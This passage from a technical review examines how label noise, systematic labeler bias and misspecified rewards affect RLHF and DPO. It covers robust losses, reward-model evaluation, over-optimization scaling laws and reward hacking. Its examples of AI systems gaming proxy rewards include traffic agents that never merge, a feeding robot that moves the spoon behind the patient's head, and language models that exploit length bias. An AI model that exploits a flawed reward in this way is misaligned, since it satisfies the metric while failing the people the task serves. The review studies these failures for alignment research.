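Flipping each label with probability ε multiplies the distance between A's share of the labels and 50% by 1 − 2ε, so the preferred answer stays ahead as long as ε is below one half. If 90% of the labels favor A before the flips and ε is 0.2, about 74% favor A afterward. The natural log-odds, which a Bradley–Terry model learns as A's lead in score, fall from 2.20 to 1.05.

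Strong preferences shrink the most. Even if everyone prefers A, only 80% of the labels favor it, so the learned lead can't exceed 1.39. This can change the result of averaging scores across people.

| Group | Share of people | True lead | Lead learned with 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% choose A | one third | 4.60 for A | 1.35 for A |
| 80% choose B | two thirds | 1.39 for B | 0.75 for B |
| Average | | 0.61 for A | 0.05 for B |

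A developer who fits a reward model to each group and averages the scores would pick the wrong answer. Random flips in the labels can similarly make a good risk look bad, as with an action that has a one-in-three chance of a very good outcome and otherwise turns out slightly worse than doing nothing.

Flips can even reverse a ranking if labelers compare only some of the pairs. Suppose A beats C 99.9% of the time, B beats D 90% of the time, and D beats C 90% of the time. The true scores put A 6.9 above C and B 4.4 above C. With 20% flips, the fitted model puts A 1.4 above C and B 2.1 above C, so B moves ahead of A. Here random label errors make the model's structure wrong, because the flipped labels no longer follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Adding the flip rate ε to the formula would fix this.

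Flips also increase the number of labels needed to detect a weak preference, roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the flip rate. Detection takes 2.8 times as many labels at a flip rate of 20%, 25 times as many at 40%, and 100 times as many at 45%.

### Why a lean toward one feature does not wash out

Suppose people prefer the shorter of two answers 60% of the time, but a fifth of the labels come from people in a hurry, who always pick the longer one. The longer answer's share is then 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 52%, so it wins, and collecting more labels in the same way would not change that. Only 12% of the labels have changed, all toward the longer answer. Flipping 12% at random would have left the shorter answer ahead with 57.6%.

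The lean toward longer answers also recurs in every pair, so a reward model can learn it as a general rule. Between two equally good answers, the longer one would get 60% of these labels, a score lead of 0.41 unrelated to quality. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same argument about labelers who share working conditions, and gives an example where the preference for one answer moves from 50% to 53%. Hardly anyone would notice that shift in a single pair, but a system that maximizes the score can exploit it in every answer. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), earlier work found that reinforcement learning greatly amplifies even a slight skew toward length in the labels.

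Some of that skew may be legitimate. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often want detail, which takes more words, so removing all effect of length from the score could remove something people value.

A few systematic errors are easy to turn into random ones. Suppose labelers are wrong 10% of the time when the better answer comes first and 30% of the time when it comes second. If the order is random, the error rate is 20% whichever answer is better. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves a general version of this. Shuffling the order doesn't fix errors caused by answer length, because moving an answer doesn't change its length.

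### Noise rate and win rate

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) gives the most alarming figure for random errors. According to its abstract, 10 percentage points more noise can lower a model's win rate by 30 points, but the paper's detailed results are much less alarming. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) repeats the figure without qualification.

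Gao and colleagues trained a large "gold" reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller language model then wrote pairs of summaries or chat replies, and the gold model labeled them. They corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels and trained the smaller model on the resulting data with direct preference optimization (DPO). The win rate is the share of test prompts on which the gold model scored the smaller model's answer higher after this training than before it.

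When the noise rate was below 30%, adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. The losses of 20 to 30 points occurred only when the noise rate was above 40%. Training still helped at 45% noise, with a win rate above 50%, but it did harm at 50% noise, where the labels carry no information.

This shape probably reflects how the number of labels needed grows with noise. Going from no noise to 10% multiplies that number by only 1.6, and a large dataset can provide the extra labels, but going from 40% to 45% quadruples it.

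The experiments also tested three ways to reduce the damage. Pulling the trained model more strongly toward its starting point did not help in general, and heavier dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, made things worse. Discarding pairs with close scores helped when the errors were concentrated on those pairs, even though it removed more than half the data. It did not help against uniform flips, which are equally common among clear and close pairs. However, the filter used the gold model's scores, and a developer who had those scores would not need the noisy labels.

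### Training losses that tolerate noise

A loss is the quantity that training tries to make small, and several groups have redesigned DPO's loss to allow for wrong labels. Conservative DPO (cDPO) treats each label as if it were only probably right. Robust DPO (rDPO), which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan introduced in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), goes further and cancels the average effect of the flips:

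[(1 − ε) × loss with the label as given − ε × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss on the correct labels, but the estimate is less precise. At ε = 0.2, the two losses have weights of 1.33 and −0.33. At ε = 0.4, the weights are 3 and −2, so chance variation in the labels has a much larger effect. At ε = 0.5, the formula divides by zero, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that no learning is possible at that point anyway.

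In its creators' tests, rDPO beat both DPO and cDPO. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) report a newer comparison in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 20,000 comparisons, with some of the labels flipped at random. A separate reward model then judged its answers against those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels, so a score of 50% means the flips did no harm.

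| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

At a flip rate of 30%, rDPO recovered about a third of the loss, and cDPO did worse than making no correction. Luo and colleagues gave both methods the true flip rate, an advantage that real developers lack.

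The last two methods estimate the reliability of each comparison separately. RW-DPO, proposed by Luo and colleagues, gives every label a weight between 1 (trust it) and 0 (reverse it), and lowers the weight when the label strongly contradicts the predictions of the model being trained. PLC-DPO estimates whether each pair is correctly labeled, flipped or tied, and combines the corresponding losses. Neither method's performance fell as more labels were flipped.

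PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance. RW-DPO placed 26% to 51% of its correction on flipped pairs, but it missed about 70% of the flips, and at least half the labels it flagged were correct. The two methods still performed equally well, and both beat DPO even when no labels were flipped. Much of their benefit must therefore come from something other than identifying flips. They may stop the model from fitting individual labels too closely.

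Any such method is also limited in what it can find. Luo and colleagues consider somebody who knows the true scores and must decide whether a single label was flipped, when both possibilities were equally likely beforehand. If the true scores differ by d, this person is wrong with a probability of at least 1/(1 + e^d), which is 27% for a difference of 1 and 5% for a difference of 3. When the scores are close, only more labels for the same pair can reveal mistakes.

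Methods that protect against noise can perform worse than standard ones when there is little of it. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the robust method DPO-PRO had an average reward of 447 to 500 under heavy noise, depending on its settings, compared with 400 for DPO. Under light noise, DPO averaged 729 and DPO-PRO averaged between 656 and 713.

### Errors that follow a pattern

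Most of these losses assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong, but *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that real disagreement is concentrated on complex or ambiguous prompts. That concentration alone may not matter much. Gao and colleagues tested two kinds of noise that mostly affected pairs of answers close in quality, and both did about as much harm as uniform flips at the same rate. But in both, the better answer in each pair was still more likely to be labeled the winner, so none of their tests included errors that systematically favor answers with a particular feature.

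In simulations, Luo and colleagues represented a preference as a set of weights on features, generated labels from it, and flipped 10% to 40% of the labels, either at random or according to a feature unrelated to the true preference. The table gives the average angle between the true and learned weights, where 0° means that the relative weights are exactly right.

| Training | Random flips | Flips tied to a feature |
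|---|---|---|
| On the correct labels | 9° | 9° |
| DPO | 22° | 34° |
| rDPO | 22° | 34° |
| RW-DPO | 22° | 32° |

This is the closest to a fair comparison of random and systematic label errors, since the error rates are the same and the correct labels give the same accuracy in both columns. Systematic errors turned the weights about 1.5 times as far from the true direction as random errors did. Robust training barely improved the direction in either case. It mainly restored the size of the weights, which random flips shrink. For random flips, rDPO cut the overall error in the weights from 0.63 to 0.41 (as a share of their true size) without improving the angle.

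Xu and colleagues tested patterned errors on real language models. They used a formula to score how likely a labeler was to misjudge each pair, based on features such as answer length, and reversed the label of every pair that scored above a cutoff. The table gives their results for DPO with a one-billion-parameter model. Accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons the model ranks correctly, and win rate is how often its answers beat those of the same model before preference training.

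| Labels flipped | Accuracy, UltraFeedback | Win rate, UltraFeedback | Accuracy, HH_Golden | Win rate, HH_Golden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 67.0% | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 60.1% | 93.5% | 34.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 56.4% | 83.5% | 30.0% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 64.7% | 73.3% | 21.1% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 64.4% | 58.6% | 26.9% |

On HH_Golden, flipping a tenth of the labels lowered the win rate by 53 points, far more than Gao and colleagues saw at any similar rate. But on UltraFeedback, flipping the same share lowered it by only 7 points, so the pattern of flips can't be the whole explanation. The preferred and rejected answers in HH_Golden differ greatly, and Xu and colleagues think this makes DPO overfit. Their main results don't include random flips at the same rates, which would have separated the effect of the pattern from the effect of the data.

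Corrections that assume a uniform flip rate recovered only part of the loss. With 30% of HH_Golden's labels flipped, rDPO reached a win rate of 58% and cDPO 38%. Xu and colleagues' method, which estimates the chance of a flip from the length of the answers, reached 88%. However, the flips were generated by the same type of formula that the method fits, with length among its inputs, so a developer who doesn't know what misleads the labelers should expect a smaller recovery.

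Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two reward models on human comparisons of chatbot answers after reversing either the 30% of pairs with the closest scores or the 30% with the clearest difference. When the close pairs were reversed, the smaller model changed its preference on 40% of pairs, almost as many as after training on pure noise (44%). It changed its preference on only 23% when the clear pairs were reversed.

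This seems to contradict Gao and colleagues, who found errors on close pairs no worse than others. The difference is that Wu reversed every close pair, so the labels always favored the worse answer. It is still odd that reversing the clear pairs did so little. In Bradley–Terry training, a label changes the model more when the model gives that label a lower probability, so reversed clear pairs should do the most damage. The result needs repeating on other data before anyone relies on it.

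Some experiments that appear to test systematic errors actually test random ones. For example, *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that reward models withstand "systematic shift" in graded labels, but each shift was equally likely to go up or down. The paper also reports a score of 0.72 on a benchmark where guessing scores 0.5, after random labels had replaced 75% of the originals. About half of random labels are correct by chance, so replacing 75% of the labels is equivalent to flipping roughly 37% of them.

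An attacker who chooses which preference labels to flip can do more harm than random or habitual errors. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) studies these attacks, in which a small number of well-chosen flips can mislead training. Most robust losses protect only against random flips.

### Does an accurate reward model train a good system?

Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons. Xu and colleagues' table gives reason to doubt this check, although they used DPO, which has no separate reward model, and computed accuracy from the trained model's own probabilities. With 10% of HH_Golden's labels flipped, the model ranked 93.5% of comparisons correctly but won only 34% of the time. With 40% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, the model ranked comparisons hardly better than chance but won 64% of the time.

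Wu found a similar discrepancy in separate reward models. Flipping 10% of the labels at random lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point but changed which answer the model scored higher in 11% of pairs. The average difference between the scores of preferred and rejected answers fell by half at a flip rate of 16% in the smaller model and 33% in the larger one. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it does not reflect how much the difference shrinks.

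He then had each reward model choose the best of up to 64 answers, a method called best-of-N sampling. With half the labels flipped, the chosen answers were no better than random ones, but their scores kept rising as the number of candidates grew. A developer who watched only the scores would have thought the answers were improving.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain why a reward model's accuracy can be a poor guide to how well it works in reinforcement learning. Training moves a language model toward answers that score higher than its other answers. If the reward model ranks them all correctly but gives them nearly the same score, the language model improves slowly. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the scores among the answers the model is likely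 to give. Cutting the variance to a thousandth raises this minimum time tenfold. An inaccurate reward model can produce faster improvement if it scores a good answer well above the others.

In their main experiment, they trained a language model with six reward models. One, which they had built to be perfectly accurate but to give similar scores to everything, improved the language model more slowly than reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the language model's own answers correctly. The table gives each property's correlation with the improvement in true reward after one pass through the training data.

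| Property of the reward model | Correlation with improvement |
|---|---|
| Variance of its scores | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the language model's own answers | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on answers from other models | −0.51 |
| Variance and accuracy combined | 0.94 |

The negative correlations are partly due to the specially built model, and they don't show that accuracy does harm. Razin and colleagues say that accuracy protects against over-optimization. With longer training, the true reward under an inaccurate model stops rising sooner and may start to fall. Best-of-N sampling also depends on accuracy, because a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best candidate, however small its lead.

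Random label flips shrink the gaps between scores, which could slow training even if accuracy hardly changes. But developers often rescale the scores, which would undo any uniform shrinkage. The only remaining effect would be that the gaps for the strongest preferences, which shrink more than the others, are still relatively too small.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested how well a benchmark predicts reward models' performance in best-of-16 sampling and reinforcement learning. Most of the benchmark requires a reward model to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores about 25. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. The researchers then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, starting from a language model that averaged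 54.1 on a similar set of tasks.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Language model after training |
|---|---|---|
| Nine built from the same model family, with similar prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three deliberately poor ones | 42.0 | 56.4 |
| | 21.9 | 54.2 |
| | 6.1 | 38.0 |
| Five built from another model or with other prompts | 65.6 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

The poor reward models were trained on flipped labels. The one that scored close to chance left the language model's score unchanged, and the one that consistently preferred wrong answers lowered it by 16 points. Above a score of about 50, further accuracy made almost no difference. The most accurate reward model, at 72.9, produced almost no improvement, apparently because it was built from a different model than the one it was training. Malik and colleagues describe a good benchmark score as necessary but not sufficient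 for strong reinforcement learning.

Other studies found similarly weak links between reward models' test scores and results after training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the first RewardBench tended to give worse results after training. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) found that on 12 control tasks, reward models that differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences produced about equally good behavior. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models fit individual users. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.37 with results after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two older benchmarks, but these figures apparently cover only six reward models.

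*R-Align* (2026) suggests a better check for reward models that write out their reasons. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.37 with the quality of the trained system, while a score that also required the reasons to be sound had a correlation of 0.95. The reward models all had accuracies between 73% and 76%, so accuracy could do little to distinguish them. Still, the result fits the idea that a reward model can pick the right answer for a bad reason, such as its length, which reinforcement learning then exploits.

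### What counts as a clean label

All these experiments measure harm relative to labels that somebody has declared correct. In Gao and colleagues' study, one reward model supplied the correct labels and also graded the results. Wu graded with a reward model trained on the uncorrupted human labels, although the participants in his study agreed with those labels only 56% of the time. Luo and colleagues and Razin and colleagues also graded with reward models. If the original labelers favored long answers, the grading model probably gives long answers higher scores too, and a trained model that rambles less would count as worse. The design can't detect a systematic error that the training labels and the grading model share. Malik and colleagues partly avoid this problem, because a program can check the answers to many of their test questions.

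The stated noise rate also leaves out errors already in the original labels. If 25% of the labels are wrong at random, flipping a random 20% of all labels makes 35% wrong in total, because some flips correct existing errors. An experiment that starts from human labels may therefore be closer to the steep part of the curve than its stated noise rate suggests. Errors in held-out labels make differences between reward models look smaller. If 25% of those labels are wrong at random, a fall in true accuracy from 90% to 80% is measured as a fall from 70% to 65%.

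None of these experiments damages a reward model's structure and its labels by comparable amounts, so we can't use them to determine which kind of error does more harm. They do show that the type of label error matters as well as the rate.

Real label errors can be large, systematic and hard to notice. UltraFeedback, the AI-labeled dataset that several of these studies use, once had a scoring bug. According to Wu, people found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples.

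## Rewards that omit or misweight what people value

A reward can be wrong even when every human judgment behind it is right, because it may leave out something people care about or give it the wrong weight. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) came closest to comparing these mistakes directly.

### Nine faulty rewards

Pan and colleagues wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks, trained agents of different sizes with each reward, and judged the results by the true reward. Depending on the task, the agent drives a few of the cars on a highway, sets social-distancing rules during a pandemic for a population modeled on Austin, Texas, flies a plane over a river in the Atari game Riverraid, or gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes.

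"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" (Pan et al., 2022) sorts faulty rewards into three kinds. A misweighted reward includes the right goals but gives them the wrong relative importance. A wrongly defined reward measures the wrong thing, such as average speed instead of commute time. A reward that is too narrow in scope measures something in only part of the area that matters.

| Task | Fault in the reward | Kind | True reward fell as agents grew | Sudden drop |
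|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighted | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Misweighted | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed instead of commute time | Wrongly defined | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Too narrow | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Health cost too small | Misweighted | No | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Wrongly defined | Yes | Yes |
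| Riverraid | Smooth movement counts too little | Misweighted | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | Wrongly defined | No | No |
| Blood sugar | Health risk instead of cost | Wrongly defined | Yes | No |

One of the four misweighted rewards led to harm, as did four of the five other rewards. In four of these five harmful cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once the agent's neural network passed a certain size. When the traffic reward was average speed, for example, agents with small networks merged onto the highway and slowed the other cars a little, while agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp and never merged. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down, but the people in the stopped cars never got to work.

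This fits the view that structure matters more than numbers, but nine cases are very few. If the kind of fault made no difference, a split at least this favorable to misweighting would still occur about one time in six. The split also depends on how the faults are classified. Leaving out political cost is the same as giving it a weight of zero, and if we count that omission as misweighting, the split becomes two out of five against three out of four.

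The table also understates the harm from wrong weights, because it only covers what happened as the agents grew larger. When Pan and colleagues trained a Riverraid agent for longer on the misweighted reward, the true reward rose at first and then fell. They also labeled a set of traffic and pandemic policies as acceptable or problematic, to test whether software could detect the bad ones. Of the policies trained on misweighted rewards, 16 of 22 were problematic, compared with 13 of 36 for wrongly defined rewards. Each policy was judged relative to others, so these counts don't measure how much harm each fault did, but they show that harm from wrong weights was not rare. The experiment also didn't match the faults in size, so it may have compared a mild misweighting with a severe error of definition.

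### Missing and superfluous features

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares leaving features out of a robot's model of what a person values with including too many. In the simulation, a person who sometimes makes mistakes gives a robot a series of orders. The robot uses them to estimate how much the person values each feature of an action. It either obeys or takes a different action that, by its estimates, the person would like better.

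With the right features, the robot eventually did better than one that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features didn't prevent this, because their estimated weights approach zero with enough orders. But when features were missing, the robot could do worse than the obedient one, since it can't learn a weight for a feature its model lacks, however many orders it receives. Milli and colleagues concluded that including too many features is far better than including too few. A wrong assumption about how reliably the person chooses had no effect on a robot that used maximum likelihood, which agrees with the later theory on wrong temperatures.

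*Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In its experiment, one agent has to infer another's reward, and the paper's method still beat the baseline after the researchers added two or five features with a true weight of zero.

Extra features are more harmful when they are correlated with the real ones in the training data. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models for three simulated robot arms on 52,326 comparisons each. The comparisons were correct, and the models' inputs included everything the true reward depended on. The table shows how well the models ranked new comparisons and how often the robots then succeeded.

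| Task | Comparisons ranked correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The feeding robot's reward model learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, but the distance between them is what matters. Nearly every spoon in the training data approached from the front, so the two measures were practically equivalent there. A robot that maximizes this reward moves the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The reaching robot learned to spin because fast movement was weakly correlated with success in the training data. Removing irrelevant features greatly improved the reaching robot's performance, almost in proportion to the number removed.

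Milli and colleagues drew every feature independently at random, so an irrelevant feature could substitute for a relevant one only briefly. Their advice to include more features is therefore sound only if the data vary enough to tell the features apart.

Tien and colleagues also tested an omission. When they hid the food from the feeding robot's reward model, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot with the same restricted view, trained on the true reward, succeeded 99% of the time, so only the reward model needed the missing information. Noisy preferences, including random flips of 10% of the labels, also made the robots much worse while test accuracy stayed high, probably because noise makes it harder to tell a feature that matters from one that merely accompanies it. Random errors did less harm in most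 of the language model experiments.

### Two goods and one budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when leaving something out of a reward must end badly. They assume that:

- people value several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better
- a shared limit on resources means that, once the limit is reached, more of one attribute requires less of another
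- each attribute has a minimum
- the reward rises with each attribute it includes, but leaves at least one out
- the system optimizes this fixed reward as far as it can.

If the system converges to a final state, every attribute missing from the reward must be at its minimum in that state. Otherwise the system could reduce a missing attribute further, use the freed resources to increase one the reward includes, and get a higher reward.

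Suppose a home-care robot has 10 hours a day to divide between housework (x hours) and keeping its owner company (y hours). The owner's utility is ln x + ln y, so each extra hour of either is worth less than the one before. At first the robot spends 2 hours on housework and 8 on company, for a utility of 2.77. The best split is 5 and 5, which gives 3.22.

If the reward counts only housework, the robot keeps moving hours from company to housework. The owner's utility rises until each gets 5 hours, returns to its starting level at 8 hours of housework and 2 of company, and keeps falling from there. If the minimum for company is 0.01 hours, utility ends at −2.30. A minimum ten times lower would reduce it by another 2.3, so only the minimum limits the harm.

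Now suppose the reward includes both goods, in the right form but with the wrong weights.

| Reward | Housework | Company | Owner's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (correct) | 5 hours | 5 hours | 3.22 |
| 60% on housework | 6 hours | 4 hours | 3.18 |
| 80% on housework | 8 hours | 2 hours | 2.77 |
| 90% on housework | 9 hours | 1 hour | 2.20 |
| Company left out | 9.99 hours | 0.01 hours | −2.30 |

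A reward that gives housework nine times the weight of company still leaves the owner an hour of company, because the reward for another minute of company rises as company gets scarcer and eventually outweighs the bias toward housework.

That protection depends on the logarithms as well as on including both goods. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum, 0.51x + 0.49y. An hour of housework then always scores more than an hour of company, so the robot cuts company to the minimum and utility falls to −2.30, the same as when the reward omits company. An error of one percentage point in a weight does as much harm as an omission because the form of the reward is also wrong. Adding a missing good to a reward may therefore achieve little if the reward doesn't also reflect that people want some of everything.

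The result also depends on how low the missing attribute can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that lowering this minimum can make the harm arbitrarily large if and only if pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. In their example, a content feed affects ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best feed scores 5 on each, for a total of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero, a feed that optimizes only revenue and engagement scores 7.1 on each of those and zero on the others, for a total of 14.1, so the loss is limited to 29%. Giving revenue and engagement twice the weight of the other two would lose 5%.

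The assumption that one attribute must come at the expense of another is just as important. If doing the housework well meant chatting with the owner all day, rewarding only the housework would do little damage, because omitting an attribute is less harmful when it is correlated with one that is rewarded.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to forbid the system to change anything its reward leaves out. In the home-care example, this keeps company at 8 hours, but it also prevents the robot from improving anything. The other is to keep updating the reward. The owner could ask for more housework while it is scarce, then switch the robot off when housework and company are at 5 hours each. This works only if the robot changes things slowly enough for the owner to react and the owner can tell what is getting scarce.

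Small errors in weights can also do severe harm when rewards accumulate over time. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies rewards that give slight credit to something useful only as a step toward the real goal. Suppose a delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery, and each delivery takes 100 steps and includes passing through a loading dock. If the reward also gives 5 points for each step at the dock, the robot earns 5 points per step by standing there and only about 1 per step by delivering, so it stays at the dock and never delivers anything.

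### Over-optimization

The home-care robot first helps its owner and then does harm, a pattern called over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judges to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimized a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as the true reward.

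They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) between the optimized language model and the original. The true reward, starting from zero, followed two simple curves:

- picking the best of n answers: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly optimization helps at first, and β how strongly the curve bends down. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at a KL of 6.25, which requires choosing among about 1,400 answers. The true reward returns to its starting level at a KL of 25, which would require choosing among about 200 billion. Best-of-n sampling is therefore fairly safe in practice, but reinforcement learning can move a model much further.

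The researchers fitted the first curve to choices among up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more labels both reduced over-optimization, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly beat guessing. A larger language model made little difference. A penalty on KL had the same effect as stopping earlier, and it didn't improve the true reward at a given distance.

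None of this harm came from errors in the judgments. The large model always labeled the answer it scored higher as the winner, so every label was correct by the experiment's standard. The smaller reward models were wrong because they had limited capacity and were trained on a limited sample of answers.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton also considered what random errors alone would do. If the true reward and the error are independent and both follow a bell curve, the expected true reward is a fixed share of the proxy reward:

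share = Var(true) / [Var(true) + Var(error)]

With equal variances, half of every gain in the proxy is a gain in true reward. This is the mildest form of the optimizer's curse because the true reward never falls, so the downturn must have another cause. Gao, Schulman and Hilton mainly attribute it to reward models failing on answers unlike those they were trained on, though they didn't test this explanation separately. A reward model might learn that longer answers are better because this was always so in its training data, and keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps. The feeding robot went wrong in the same way. If the explanation is right, random errors mostly lower α, while errors of structure and coverage raise β.

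More recent theory also supports the view that random label errors are the lesser problem. Aouad and colleagues proved that, with enough comparisons, labels with Bradley–Terry noise can support almost the same gain in true reward as perfect labels. Their curve also fitted experiments with noisy labels. But their theory treats each answer separately, so it includes no features that a reward model could miss.

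Methods without a separate reward model also over-optimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also describes DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* finds that DPO can reverse preferences even with unlimited data that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The paper's proposed fix, AuxDPO, adds variables so that training can reach rewards the language model alone could not express.

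### Rare, very large errors

Random errors can do much more harm if they don't follow a bell curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found that whether a penalty on KL protects against errors in the reward depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly the chance of an error shrinks as its size grows. Very large errors are almost impossible when the tail is light, as in a bell curve, and rare but much more common when it is heavy.

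For example, suppose the chance that an answer's score is too high by more than t is 1/t³, for any t above 1. The standard deviation of these errors is only 0.87. Now suppose a language model behaves as before 99% of the time and otherwise gives answers whose errors exceed 1,000. Its average proxy reward rises by about 15, at a KL of only 0.15. If it instead gives one answer in 100,000 with an error above one million, the average rises by the same amount at a KL of 0.0003. With normally distributed errors of the same standard deviation, that rise would require a KL of about 150. When errors are heavy-tailed, a system can therefore get a very large proxy reward while staying very close to the original model and becoming no more useful.

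Choosing answers by their scores has the same problem. If true quality and error both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an answer that scores 20 has a true quality of 10 on average. With the heavy-tailed errors above, an error of 20 has a 1 in 8,000 chance, while a true quality of 10 is still practically impossible. So nearly every answer that scores above 20 is an ordinary one with a huge error.

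Two reward models can therefore have errors of the same average size but tolerate very different amounts of optimization. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, found their scores consistent with light tails, and searched for strange text with a very high score. The best example they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would require a KL divergence of about 13, while raising the average score by less than 0.03.

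This is only partly reassuring, because light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and the models were small (1.4 and 7 billion parameters). The theorems showing good results with light tails also assume that errors are independent of true quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice. On the other hand, a system in training may never find the harmful policies, and capping the reward rules out the worst case.

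It also matters whether an error overrates or underrates an answer. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning generally moves a language model toward answers that score above its starting average. If an answer's incorrect score is below that average, the answer usually gains no probability, and the error is harmless unless the answer was among the very best. Overrated answers are the main danger, and an average error rate doesn't distinguish them from underrated ones.

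### Staying close to known behavior

A reward can correlate with what people want and still be harmful. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, most of the faulty rewards, including harmful ones, were positively correlated with the true reward, so choosing rewards by their correlation would not have helped much. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a reward as a mixture of true acceptability and a spurious feature. Suppose true acceptability makes up 80% of the reward and the spurious feature 20%. An answer with an acceptability of 0.6 and none of the spurious feature scores 0.48, while an answer with an acceptability of only 0.5 and a full point of the spurious feature scores 0.60.

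Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking around this problem. Under their definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations that some starting policy produces, and optimizing the proxy must give a lower true reward than the starting policy. This is stricter than the definition in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, which counts any shift toward outputs with a high proxy reward and a worse true one.

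They prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Both gains are in standard deviations under the starting policy, and r is the correlation. The last term, χ², measures how far the optimized system's situations and actions have moved from the starting policy's. If r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4 instead, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

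Laidlaw and colleagues then trained systems on faulty rewards with and without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better.

| Task | Starting policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, best penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
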